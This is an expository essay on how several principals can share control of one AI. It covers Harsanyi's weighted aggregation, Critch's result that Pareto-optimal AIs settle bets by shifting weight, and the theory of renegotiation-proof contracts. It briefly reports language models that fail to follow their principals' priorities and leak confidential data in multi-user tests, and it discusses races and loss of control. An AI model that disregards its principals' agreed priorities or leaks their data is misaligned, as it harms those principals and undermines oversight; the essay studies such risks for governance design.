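# Keeping an agreement to share control of an AI once some parties have lost by it

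## What principals agree to when they share an AI

A control agreement is a set of terms by which several parties share one AI system. The parties, or principals, may be people, companies or states. The AI acts for all of them, and their interests will sometimes conflict, so before it acts they have to decide how much each of them counts when it cannot serve everyone fully. In effect they choose a policy, a rule that specifies what the AI will do in response to anything it might observe. A couple who buy a household robot have to make such a choice, and so would two governments that built one very powerful system together instead of one each.

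Terms of this kind can look good to every principal when they sign and still leave one of them with nothing a year later. That principal will then be tempted to renegotiate or withdraw, and sensible principals will have expected this from the others.

### Weights and Harsanyi's theorem

Theorists start from utilities to put the terms into a form that a machine can follow. A principal's utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the principal likes better. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, with each outcome counted according to its probability. A principal's weight, or priority, is how much that principal's expected utility counts in the AI's objective at a given moment. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the principals' aims into one objective.

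Assistants that serve a whole team already come close to needing a control agreement. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model such an assistant as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, within hard limits on what it may do or disclose. Someone outside the model sets the weights. They tested 26 language models on three office tasks: handling conflicting orders from people of different rank, responding to requests for confidential data, and scheduling a meeting. The models followed instructions much less well when the orders conflicted, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. The tests used simple rules (higher rank wins, or everyone counts equally), so they don't show how well a model would follow finer weights. Still, a control agreement depends on the AI following the priorities its principals gave it, and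 these models often failed to do so.

A minimum demand on any aggregation rule is that it should waste nothing. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what this demand implies for a group whose members agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the premises: every member ranks gambles by expected utility, the group does so too, and the group follows its members whenever they are unanimous. The group must then be maximising

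W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utilities and w₁ to wₙ are positive constants (one can add a further constant, which changes no ranking). In words, common beliefs imply fixed weights. Whatever the AI later observes, each principal counts for as much as on the first day.

In an agreement based on this formula, a weight is meaningless until the parties also fix the scale of the utilities. If Alice doubles all her utilities and halves her weight, the AI's behaviour stays the same. A clause that gives two companies "equal weight" is therefore meaningless unless another clause specifies how to measure each company's gains.

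Harsanyi's theorem still holds approximately when the premise about unanimity is slightly violated. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if a group violates it only within some margin, the group's utility stays within half that margin of a weighted sum. The theorem is far more sensitive to the premise about beliefs. Harsanyi's gambles are like roulette, where everybody uses the same odds, whereas people betting on a horse race use their own. Mongin and Pivato explain that the theorem fails in the second case, because if two members differ both in what they want and in what they expect, no expected-utility ranking for the group can respect every preference they share. Companies and states that negotiate over a new technology are surely more like people betting on a horse race.

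### A bet over a cake

The standard example comes from Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and reappears with small changes in Critch and Russell (2017), *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake and either split it in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but they disagree about how it will look to the robot. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance it will look red and a 10% chance it will look green, and Bob thinks the reverse. Each knows the other's odds, knows that the other knows theirs, and has no wish to revise their own. Critch calls this last assumption critical, because people usually do revise when they learn that a partner disagrees with them.

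An even split gives Alice and Bob each 20 for certain. Suppose instead that they instruct the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, using his own odds, also expects 27. Both prefer this policy to the even split, and it is Pareto optimal.

No robot with fixed weights can carry it out. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the cake then scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20 whatever r is. So Alice gets the whole cake if r is above two thirds, Bob gets it if r is below one third, and the robot splits it for any r in between. The colour doesn't affect these scores, so it can affect the robot's choice only when two actions tie. If r is exactly two thirds, giving Alice the cake ties with splitting it, and the robot could let the colour decide between them.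 But Bob would still never receive more than half the cake, so he could not expect more than 20.

Once the robot has seen the cake, the winner-takes-all policy shifts weight towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted the observation. Critch proved that a Pareto optimal policy for principals with different beliefs has to settle bets between them in this way. The principals need not think of their agreement as a bet. If one company expects regulators to approve a product and its partner expects a refusal, terms that suit both will tend to favour the first company after an approval and the second after a refusal.

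Now the robot reports "red". Alice has a whole cake, worth 30, and Bob has nothing. Economists call a judgement made before the uncertain event *ex ante* and one made after it *ex post*. Ex ante, Bob was right to prefer the bet to the split, given what he believed. Ex post, he would be 20 better off if he had never agreed to it. The robot has not malfunctioned, and the outcome is not wasteful, since any slice Bob gets must come from Alice. With only this one cake at stake, Bob has no proposal that she would freely accept.

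Critch and Russell suggest that contracts which settle bets openly could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals stay willing to honour the contract afterwards. Their model does not test this condition, because its principals choose a policy and then have no further part in events. They leave the case where principals keep some active control over the system to future work.

### A bet is not insurance

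People also sign agreements whose payoff depends on chance even when they agree about everything. With the same cake and utilities, suppose a fair coin will decide who gets the whole cake, and both people accept the odds. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. If they agree beforehand to split the cake equally, each gets 20. Splitting it helps because the first half of the cake is worth 20 to either person and the second half only 10, so moving half from the winner to the loser raises their total utility.

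After the toss, the winner regrets the promise. She has a whole cake and must give half away, which leaves her 10 worse off.

| | Bet on the colour | Insurance against the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Each is 90% sure of a different colour | Both put the odds at 50:50 |
| Expected by each without the deal | 20 (even split) | 15 (all or nothing) |
| Expected by each with the deal | 27 | 20 |
| Result once the event is known | 30 for one, 0 for the other | 20 for each |
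| Who gains if the deal is undone | The unlucky one, from 0 to 20 | The lucky one, from 20 to 30 |

Insurance deals and bets may be hard to enforce for different reasons. The party that wants to leave an insurance deal has just become richer and already holds the goods, so it may be able to leave simply by not paying. Someone who wants to leave a bet has just become poorer and must take something back from people who are now in a stronger position, but may have very little to lose by trying. Since Bob's share is zero after he loses the bet, Alice cannot hold him to the deal by threatening to withhold it.

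The two deals also differ in where the gain comes from. Insurance makes both parties better off on odds they both accept. In the bet, each party expects 27, but at most one of them can be correct, and people disagree about whether a committee should make such bets at all. But principals who disagree about facts and want Pareto optimal terms will end up with terms that include bets, whether or not they planned any. What follows is mainly about the party that loses such a bet.

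### Three ways for the deal to come undone

Control agreements can fail after signing in ways that call for different remedies, and it helps to keep them apart from the start.

Renegotiation is a change to the agreement that every principal accepts. It is often harmless, but it can undermine terms that work only as threats. Suppose Alice and Bob instruct the robot to throw the cake away if either of them tampers with it, and Bob tampers. Both would now rather eat the cake than throw it away, so they agree to cancel the penalty. If Bob foresaw this, the penalty never deterred him. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the principals would never all accept a later change to it.

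Repudiation is one principal's refusal to keep honouring the agreement, against the will of the others, as when Bob unplugs the robot after "red". Whether he does so depends on his exit payoff, what he can expect to get by repudiating. If a scuffle over the cake would probably end in an even split, his exit payoff is close to 20, while he gets 0 under the agreement. An agreement is self-enforcing, meaning it needs no outside enforcer, if it gives every principal at least their exit payoff at every moment. If the terms don't do this, the parties can try a binding precommitment, an arrangement that removes the option to repudiate or penalises it heavily.

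The remaining danger is that a committee may bargain afresh each time a decision comes up, without anyone breaking a promise. If Alice and Bob meet after the robot has seen the cake, and always agree to an even split, their bet never takes effect. Both can predict this, so each expects 20 instead of the 27 that a lasting agreement offered. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the time it is made but the same decision-maker would later drop it without having learned anything unforeseen.

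A group can abandon its own plan even if all its members reason perfectly. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. The group averages their utilities and probabilities to reach a verdict. The first gentleman is 90% sure that the second has no superior weapon; the second puts the probability at only 30%. On the group's initial figures, a duel would be slightly better than no duel if there turned out to be no such weapon (0.08 against 0). Then both men learn that there is none. Each updates correctly, the group averages their new beliefs, and the duel now comes out worse than no duel, at −0.19. The group has dropped its plan in the case the plan provided for. The new average gives both men equal weight again, although the first had given the news three times the probability that the second had. Dietrich concludes that such a group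 cannot form stable plans and carry them out.

All of this depends partly on the amendment rule, which sets whose consent is needed to change the agreement. If there are two principals and changes must be unanimous, Alice can block any revision that Bob proposes. If there are three principals and a majority is enough, Bob needs only one of the other two to agree to his revision.

### The alternative to sharing

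Principals who cannot agree, or who do not trust an agreement to hold, can each build a system of their own. Critch's reason for studying the problem is that if bargaining over a shared AI is hard, states will build separate ones and may race to develop them, leaving less time to make each one safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda from 2020, lists "avoiding races by sharing control" as an objective. It gives a hypothetical example of two development teams, each convinced that its own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. With a mediator's help, they settle which of them would probably win a race, then merge on terms that give the likely winner slightly more influence. ARCHES also warns that a committee's members may split off and build competing systems if the shared AI does not follow the committee's instructions well enough.

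A race has since become less hypothetical. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI first. They see three dangers in a race: a rival may get there first, the fear of falling behind may start a war, and haste may cause humanity to lose control of the technology. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which leaves some room for a bargain.

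It is unclear whether states could keep such an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that participants in a single global development project could balance progress against safety without worrying about rivals. But the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful compared with any one of them. The cake example shows that both parties can prefer a bet to an even split, but it does not show that sharing is better than racing, which depends on what each party could get alone.

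That fallback can change after signing, and the AI's design can change it. The 2020 agenda discusses who should be able to order a shutdown, and allows that for safety, each overseer of some systems might have that power without needing the others' agreement. If Bob has this power in the cake example, he can threaten to switch the robot off after "red" but before it hands anything over. He would lose nothing if it shut down, while Alice would lose 30, so she would do better to offer him half the cake and keep 20. This is formally a renegotiation because both consent, but Alice consents only because Bob can repudiate the agreement. If each expects the other to use the switch after losing, neither can count on more than the 20 that an even split would have given them from the start.

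## Predicting which principal will lose priority, and how fast

Bob has a reason to switch off the AI only once he has lost by the agreement. Before they sign, the parties can estimate how likely that is and how long it would take, using Critch's theorem that a Pareto optimal AI has to settle bets. In the theorem's exact form, the AI multiplies each principal's weight after every observation by the probability that principal had given to that observation.

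### Why the weights have to move

The proof starts from the pairs of payoffs that the possible policies give Alice and Bob, where each payoff is that person's expected utility according to their own beliefs. In the cake example, always giving Alice the cake yields (30, 0), and the bet on the colour yields (27, 27). A milder bet, in which Alice gets the whole cake after red but the robot splits it after green, yields (29, 18).

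Critch and Russell assume that the AI may also choose between policies at random, once, at the start. If it tosses a fair coin between two policies, each principal expects the average of their payoffs under the two. On a graph with Alice's payoff on one axis and Bob's on the other, varying the odds makes every point on the straight line between two attainable points attainable too. The attainable points therefore form a convex polygon.

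Because it has no dents, each point on the polygon's upper right edge lies on some straight line that leaves the whole polygon on one side. The slope of that line corresponds to a pair of weights. So a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and together equal to 1, for which the policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

where E₁ is the expectation by Alice's beliefs and E₂ the expectation by Bob's. (If one weight is zero, the AI must also break ties in favour of the neglected principal.) The difference from Harsanyi's formula is that each utility is averaged with its owner's probabilities instead of probabilities that everyone shares.

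Because the polygon has corners, a range of opening weights can lead to the same policy. The even bet is the best policy for the cake as long as Alice's opening weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, so the robot would do the same thing whether she started with 30% or 70%. At exactly 9/11 the even bet ties with the milder one, and Critch points out that in such cases the weights do not determine which payoffs the principals get. The theorem also doesn't identify which weights are acceptable. A policy that serves Alice alone is Pareto optimal too, and the formula doesn't include what Bob could get without a deal.

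The AI's problem can be restated as one in which someone tosses a biased coin before the AI starts and hides the result. With probability w₁ the coin lands on Alice's side, so the world works as Alice believes and the AI earns Alice's utility. With probability w₂ it lands on Bob's side, and Bob's beliefs and utility apply instead. The AI's expected payoff in this problem is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], the same sum it had to maximise before. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal for the two principals if and only if it is the best policy for a single decision-maker who doesn't know how the coin fell.

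Such a decision-maker learns about the coin from experience. By Bayes' rule, after observations o, the probability that the coin fell on Alice's side is proportional to w₁P₁(o), where P₁(o) is the probability that Alice gave to those observations. Bob's side gets w₂P₂(o). At every later moment, then, the AI should choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

which is the theorem. The probabilities take the AI's own past actions as given, so Alice earns no credit for guessing what the AI would decide to do. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and cancel out, and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

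Critch calls the coin a fiction, and an odd one, since it ties a question of fact (how the world works) to one of value (whose utility counts). But the principals cannot easily avoid this by giving the AI one neutral set of beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers a planner who must follow a group's members whenever they agree, where each member may find a range of probabilities plausible. The planner must give at least one member zero weight from the start unless some forecast is among the most plausible for every member. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the requirement that the group rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Under both requirements, the group can respect everyone's preferences only if all members share a single forecast. Critch's rule instead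 gives each principal a positive weight at the start, which observations can then take away.

### Working out the odds

The rule is easiest to use as a statement about odds:

new odds for Alice = old odds × P₁(observation) / P₂(observation)

Suppose the AI repeatedly checks whether a delivery arrived on time. Alice gives this a probability of 0.6 each time and Bob gives it 0.5. Each on-time delivery multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each late one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and twenty deliveries in a row arrive on time, the ratio becomes 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, and Alice has 97% of the weight.

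Such a run is very unlikely. Even by Alice's own estimate it has a chance of about 1 in 27,000. In an ordinary sequence the failures undo most of what the occurrences gain for her, so the average pace is much slower. If 0.6 is the true rate, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

per observation. Odds of 19 to 1, which give Alice 95% of the weight, have a logarithm of 2.94, and 2.94/0.0201 is about 146 observations. Luck still counts for a lot at that point. After 146 observations Bob would have the larger weight in roughly one case out of nine, although Alice is right and he is wrong.

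The pace depends heavily on the size of the disagreement. The table assumes that Alice's estimate of 0.6 is correct and that the weights start equal.

| Bob's estimate | Observations until Alice leads 2 to 1, on average | Until she leads 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 34 | 146 |
| 0.55 | 136 | 578 |
| 0.59 | 3,340 | 14,200 |

Halving Bob's error makes the process take about four times as long. A disagreement of a few percentage points would never shift priority much if the AI made one relevant observation a month, but if it made thousands a day, Bob could lose his priority within a week over a difference that neither party thought worth discussing.

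Every observation the AI makes counts toward the parties' priority, even if it has nothing to do with their conflict of interest. If Alice is a better judge of traffic and weather, and the AI watches traffic and weather, she will gain influence over its decisions about everything else. A disagreement about something the AI will never observe has no effect on priority. Choosing what the AI monitors therefore partly determines who will control it.

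Bob signs because he expects to gain priority. If he and Alice start with equal weights, a single observation raises Alice's weight to 54.5% if the event occurs and lowers it to 44.4% if it doesn't. By her probabilities, her expected weight is then 0.6 × 54.5 + 0.4 × 44.4 = 50.5%. Bob's expected weight, by his probabilities, is also 50.5%. In the cake example, where they disagree much more, each expects to end up with 82%.

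Alice and Bob each expect to gain priority whenever they assign different probabilities to what the AI will observe. The AI's blended forecast is m(o) = w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o), where w₁ and w₂ are Alice's and Bob's current weights and P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities they give to observation o. By her own beliefs, Alice's expected new weight is w₁ times the sum of P₁(o)²/m(o) over all possible observations. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this sum is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if Alice and Bob give every observation the same probability. The same is true of Bob. So a principal who is heading for a loss will sincerely forecast a gain, and asking the parties will not establish who is likely to lose.

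A third party's forecast of what the AI will observe can help predict which principal will lose priority, and how fast. Let q(o) be the probability the forecast gives to observation o, and P₁(o) the probability Alice gives it. The relative entropy of q with respect to Alice's beliefs, the sum of q(o) × ln(q(o)/P₁(o)), measures how far her forecasts are from q. If q is right, the same quantity for Bob minus Alice's is the average amount by which the log odds will move towards Alice with each observation. Someone judging a draft agreement could repeat the calculation with several forecasts to see whether the same party loses every time.

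### Being less wrong, more patient or more open-minded

Economists had found the same arithmetic in markets before Critch applied it to AI. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies how Pareto optimal allocations treat traders who disagree about the chances of future events. In its leading example, the ratio of two traders' wealth follows the odds formula above exactly, and a trader with correct beliefs ends up with everything. If nobody is correct, everything goes to the trader whose beliefs have the lowest relative entropy with respect to the true probabilities, however wrong those beliefs are.

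A small difference in the true frequency can decide which principal loses priority. If deliveries arrive on time 56% of the time, Alice, who said 0.6, slowly beats Bob, who said 0.5. At 54%, she slowly loses to him. A third principal who said 0.55 would beat both of them in either case. If two principals are exactly equally wrong, the weights never settle. Blume and Easley show that each of two such traders holds nearly everything for a lasting share of the time and nearly nothing for another. Under a control agreement, both principals would then spend long periods losing, and both would at some point be tempted to leave.

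Patience also affects who loses priority. A discount factor measures it as the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes one period later. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), by the same two economists, shows that discount factors and beliefs together determine who vanishes from a Pareto optimal allocation. *The Market Organism* gives each trader an index, the logarithm of their discount factor minus the relative entropy of their beliefs, and every trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. Suppose Alice correctly believes the probability is 0.6 but has a discount factor of 0.97 per observation, while Bob wrongly believes it is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.99. Bob's greater patience raises his index by ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 0.0204 relative to Alice's, and his error lowers it by 0.0201, so his index is very slightly higher. A state that plans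 for decades might therefore keep priority over a better-informed company with quarterly targets.

So far, Alice and Bob have kept their estimates fixed. The theorem also covers principals who expect to learn, because the probability a learner gives to a sequence of events is the product of successive forecasts, which improve as they learn. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares traders who learn in different ways. Against a rival who has learned the truth from a short list of candidates, a trader with a fixed error of size ε keeps more than half the wealth for a time on the order of 1/ε², which fits the fourfold slowdown in the table. A trader who starts with an open mind does much better than the one with the fixed error, but still loses to a trader who was right from the beginning.

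Suppose that Carol starts by considering every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely and learns from each observation, and that the event occurs exactly 60% of the time. After 100 observations, the odds favour Alice over Carol by about 8 to 1 and over Bob by about 7 to 1. After 10,000, they favour Alice over Carol by 81 to 1 and over Bob by an 88-digit number to 1. Carol's losses slow as she learns the true rate, while Bob keeps losing because he never corrects his error. If the true rate had been 0.8, Carol would have beaten them both.

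Easley and colleagues also found some ways to lose badly:

- A trader who keeps betting nothing on an event that can happen will be wiped out, with no chance of recovery. In a control agreement, a principal who gives zero probability to something the AI then observes loses all weight for good, unless the other principals had ruled it out too.
- A Bayesian who has nearly settled on one model adapts slowly when the world changes. If the true rate were 0.6 for 1,000 observations and then fell to 0.5, Bob would need almost another 1,000 just to get back to an equal weight. Easley and colleagues propose that learners add a small, shrinking amount to every weight after each update, so that none becomes too small to recover.
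- Tiny random errors in how heavily a learner counts each new observation prevent the learner from ever settling, even if the errors average out to zero. An AI that applied the weight rule sloppily might keep shifting priority in response to recent luck.

These results are about markets in which traders ignore any effect their own bets have on prices. The same arithmetic applies to a shared AI because both processes multiply shares by the same ratios. But a state that loses priority might refuse to accept the loss, which a trader who loses money can't do.

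### When the loser notices

A falling weight does not harm a principal until the AI acts on it. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the rule and looked for the moment when the losing principal's prospects collapse, to learn when a party "may be tempted to end cooperation".

Desai and colleagues used FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal. Their version has two goals, one for each principal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 chance of landing the agent on a neighbouring square it did not choose. The agent always sees its own position, and it tracks the two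 weights as the probabilities that it is in each principal's world. They computed its policy with a method that solves the problem at a sample of possible weights, in this case 331.

In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied the odds in favour of Principal 1 by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so after eight in a row they had grown about sixfold. At frame 9 the agent turned downwards and went to goal 1 instead.

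In the second run the ice was slippery, and the first move failed. Principal 1 had assigned zero probability to such a failure, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues estimated the reward the losing principal would expect at each position along the route. They ran 100 simulations from each position, in a world that worked as that principal believed, and averaged the rewards. In the first run, Principal 2 thought until frame 9 that the agent had a high chance of reaching goal 2, and the expected reward fell sharply only when the agent changed course. In the second run, Principal 1 knew after one move that goal 1 was lost.

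The two runs differ in how much warning the loser gets. Principal 2 lost weight with every successful move, starting with the first, but the agent kept walking towards goal 2, so a principal who watched only the expected reward would have noticed nothing for eight moves. If the parties can read the weights, they can see the loss earlier, work out in advance the level at which the AI will change course, and use the table of observations above to estimate roughly when it will do so. In the cake example, the robot stops splitting the cake and gives Alice everything once her odds pass 2 to 1. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, that would take about 34 observations, long before her lead looks overwhelming.

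Principal 2 still had some hope after the turn, because one slip would have proved Principal 1 wrong and given Principal 2 all of the weight. A loser in that position might sensibly wait, but Principal 1 in the second run had no reason to. If this carries over to real agreements, principals with rigid beliefs will want to leave suddenly and early, while those who had the odds a bit wrong will want to leave later, around when the AI visibly starts to work for someone else.

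One small grid is weak evidence for that. Desai and colleagues report one route for each world, and no principal in the experiment could actually quit, so they measured a motive for leaving, not a decision to leave. Two of the three NeurIPS referees for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) wanted stronger experiments. One of them objected that the problem has very few states and that the agent can see everything in it, although the theory is about agents that cannot. In a larger problem, the AI might shift its efforts little by little, and the loser's expected payoff could then fall gradually instead of suddenly.

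### What the forecast takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can disagree in this way only if they started from different beliefs. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch defended different starting points as realistic, because people differ in their genes and cultures, but doubted that real people ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. In his experience, parties who keep talking always find some confusion or difference in information that neither had noticed. For example, two people may argue about whether a lack of privacy will make users "distressed" and discover late that they mean different things by the word. If they sign the agreement before discovering this, the AI will shift weight between them because of a misunderstanding.

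Private information makes the forecast even less reliable. If Bob has already seen confidential test results, his probabilities are evidence, and Alice ought to move hers towards them. If she signs without knowing what he has seen, she is in effect betting against someone better informed, and she will lose priority steadily. Critch suggests that principals could trade, with Alice conceding some weight in return for Bob's information, but gives no procedure. Anyone who represents the less informed party should at least ask why the other side is so confident.

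The rule also depends on principals reporting their beliefs honestly. One of the NeurIPS referees hoped that the rule would reward honesty automatically, since a principal whose forecasts fit the facts gains weight. Critch was less confident, and the cake example supports his doubt. Suppose the weights start equal and Bob truthfully reports a 10% chance of red. Alice believes the chance is 90% but reports 50%. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 83% and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 36%, which is enough for the robot to split the cake, so she no longer risks getting nothing. Bob has the same incentive to misreport. The table shows the payoff each expects given their true beliefs, with Alice's first.

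| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice and Bob each do better by feigning ignorance, whatever the other does. If both do it, the weights never change, and they get the even split that the bet was meant to improve on. An honest forecast maximises the expected logarithm of a principal's odds, but each principal wants cake, and how much they get depends on whether their weight passes certain thresholds. A control agreement that relies on stated beliefs therefore needs an independent check on them, such as the forecasts that each party used for its own investments.

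Even honest principals may be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. The rule requires a probability for every sequence of observations the AI might make, and two of the referees doubted that people could supply these. In practice the AI would have to infer most of them, and its inferences would affect who gets priority. In the first table, Bob is outweighed 19 to 1 after 578 observations if the AI ascribes a figure of 0.55 to him, but only after about 14,200 if the figure is 0.59.

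Finally, the formula accounts for how the AI's actions affect what it observes, but not for what Alice and Bob do after signing. Real principals can affect those observations too. A company that forecast weak demand for a product may be able to reduce that demand, and so gain priority by making its own forecast come true. A principal who sees the weights shifting against them can also propose new terms, threaten to leave, or insist that the committee reconsider.

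## Testing the agreement against renegotiation and repeated bargaining

A principal who has lost priority can propose new terms, but the others will accept them only if they gain as well. The parties can therefore test a draft before signing it by asking, for each situation that might arise, whether they would all then prefer some other terms. If so, they will probably switch when the time comes, which makes the original terms unreliable. *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* counts a contract as renegotiation-proof only if it passes this test at every stage.

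Courts do not usually interfere when the parties to a contract agree to replace it, as Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*. They survey research that found this freedom can leave the parties worse off, judged at the time of signing. The terms most at risk are those that work only as threats, such as Alice and Bob's instruction to throw the cake away after tampering.

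### Threats that both sides would cancel

*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. Suppose the contract obliges them to produce so much that any newcomer would lose money. If the rival enters anyway, the firm and the workers would both do better to produce less, so they rewrite the contract. If everyone has the same information, the rival foresees this and the contract does not deter it. Two states would have the same problem if they instructed a shared AI to retaliate against any competing project in a way that would be ruinous for themselves.

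In 1988, Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole studied a related problem, in which a seller would like to promise never to cut a price. Once a buyer has refused the high price, both of them are better off with a lower one. A buyer who knows this will wait. Doval and Skreta (2020) recall in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* that, under some conditions, a monopolist who sells a durable good and cannot commit to future prices loses essentially all profit.

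*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) gives a numerical example in which two players meet twice. At each meeting they can cooperate and get 4 each, but a player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. They also have two safe arrangements, one giving them 3 each and the other 1 each. An arrangement is safe if neither player would gain by departing from it alone. The players agree to cooperate at the first meeting, then use the better safe arrangement at the second if nobody has cheated and the worse one if somebody has.

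The threat works if both players believe it. Ignoring any discount for delay, an honest player gets 4 + 3 = 7 and a cheat gets 5 + 1 = 6. But once somebody has cheated, both players would rather have 3 than 1. If they can talk before the second meeting, they will presumably pick the better arrangement, and the cheat gets 5 + 3 = 8. Neither will then cooperate at the first meeting, so the most each can count on is 3 + 3 = 6, which is 1 less than if they could not renegotiate.

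A clause that shuts a shared AI down for a year whenever a principal tampers with it fails the test in the same way if the innocent principals would also be worse off without the AI. A threat never to trust someone again fails too. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare such a threat to a parent warning a child that after one lie the parent will never believe the child again. Neither the parent nor the child wants that, so they will make peace.

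Kivinen and Kuzmics studied a decision-maker who depends repeatedly on a better informed expert with somewhat different aims. If the decision-maker could credibly threaten to ignore a lying expert forever, the expert would tell the truth and the decision-maker could use the information entirely for their own benefit. Kivinen and Kuzmics proved that no renegotiation-proof arrangement comes close to this outcome. The decision-maker has to make some concessions to the expert, such as choosing a compromise even when the expert has told the whole truth. A company whose engineers are the only people who understand a shared AI could expect similar concessions from its partners.

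### The weak and the strong test

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) and *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (Bernheim and Ray, 1989), written independently, give the standard definitions of renegotiation-proofness for parties who deal with each other indefinitely. Both start with plans that no player would ever gain by departing from alone. Such a plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it also never leads to a point where both players would be better off switching to what the plan prescribes in some other situation.

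Farrell and Maskin illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1. A threat to stop cooperating forever fails the weak test, because once someone has cheated, both players would prefer to go back to cooperating and getting 2 each.

A threat passes the renegotiation test if carrying it out rewards the victim. After an offence, the offender has to cooperate for one round while the victim cheats, and then both go back to cooperating. The victim gets 3 in that round, so does not want to cancel the punishment. A player who offends gains 1 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, so offending is not worthwhile as long as the player values a payoff in the next round at more than a third of the same payoff now. By the same calculation,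 the offender will accept the punishment rather than refuse and face it one round later.

For a control agreement, this suggests that a penalty should move priority from the offender to the other principals rather than simply destroy something. Farrell and Maskin show that sufficiently patient players can sustain an agreement if, for each player, there is a punishment that keeps that player below the agreed payoff, however well they resist, and gives the other player at least as much as agreed. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in one step of the proof by making the condition slightly more demanding.

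The condition is hard to meet when one player has a small share. Farrell and Maskin apply it to two firms that secretly divide a monopoly's profit. If the firms compete by setting prices, the deal can survive only if each gets at least about 32% of the profit. A firm with less has so little to lose that its partner could not punish it without giving up some of its own profit. If the firms compete by choosing quantities, each needs more than one ninth. These figures are specific to those two markets, and nobody has worked out the equivalent for a shared AI. But bet-settling can push a principal's weight below any such minimum, and a penalty that reduces Bob's priority has little effect when he has none left.

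A threat can also stop working because the relationship has become more valuable. In another of Ray's examples, a lender deters default by threatening to make the borrower use a less profitable project. The lender earns the same interest either way, so it has no reason to relent. When more rounds remain, the borrower has more to lose by defaulting, so the lender can safely lend more. However, the less profitable project can use only a limited amount of money. Once loans would exceed that limit, the lender would earn less interest by carrying out the threat. Both sides would then want to cancel it, so lending falls back to its original size. In a long relationship, cooperation therefore breaks down periodically. Similarly, penalties that once worked may fail if a shared AI becomes so useful that the innocent parties are no longer willing to restrict it.

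Even a bad plan can pass the weak test. Ray notes that two players who always cheat each other pass it, because their plan prescribes the same actions in every situation and so gives them nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong test as well. A plan passes it if the plan passes the weak test and never leads to a point where both players would prefer some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Some games have no plan that passes the strong test, including the game between firms that compete on price, if the firms are patient enough.

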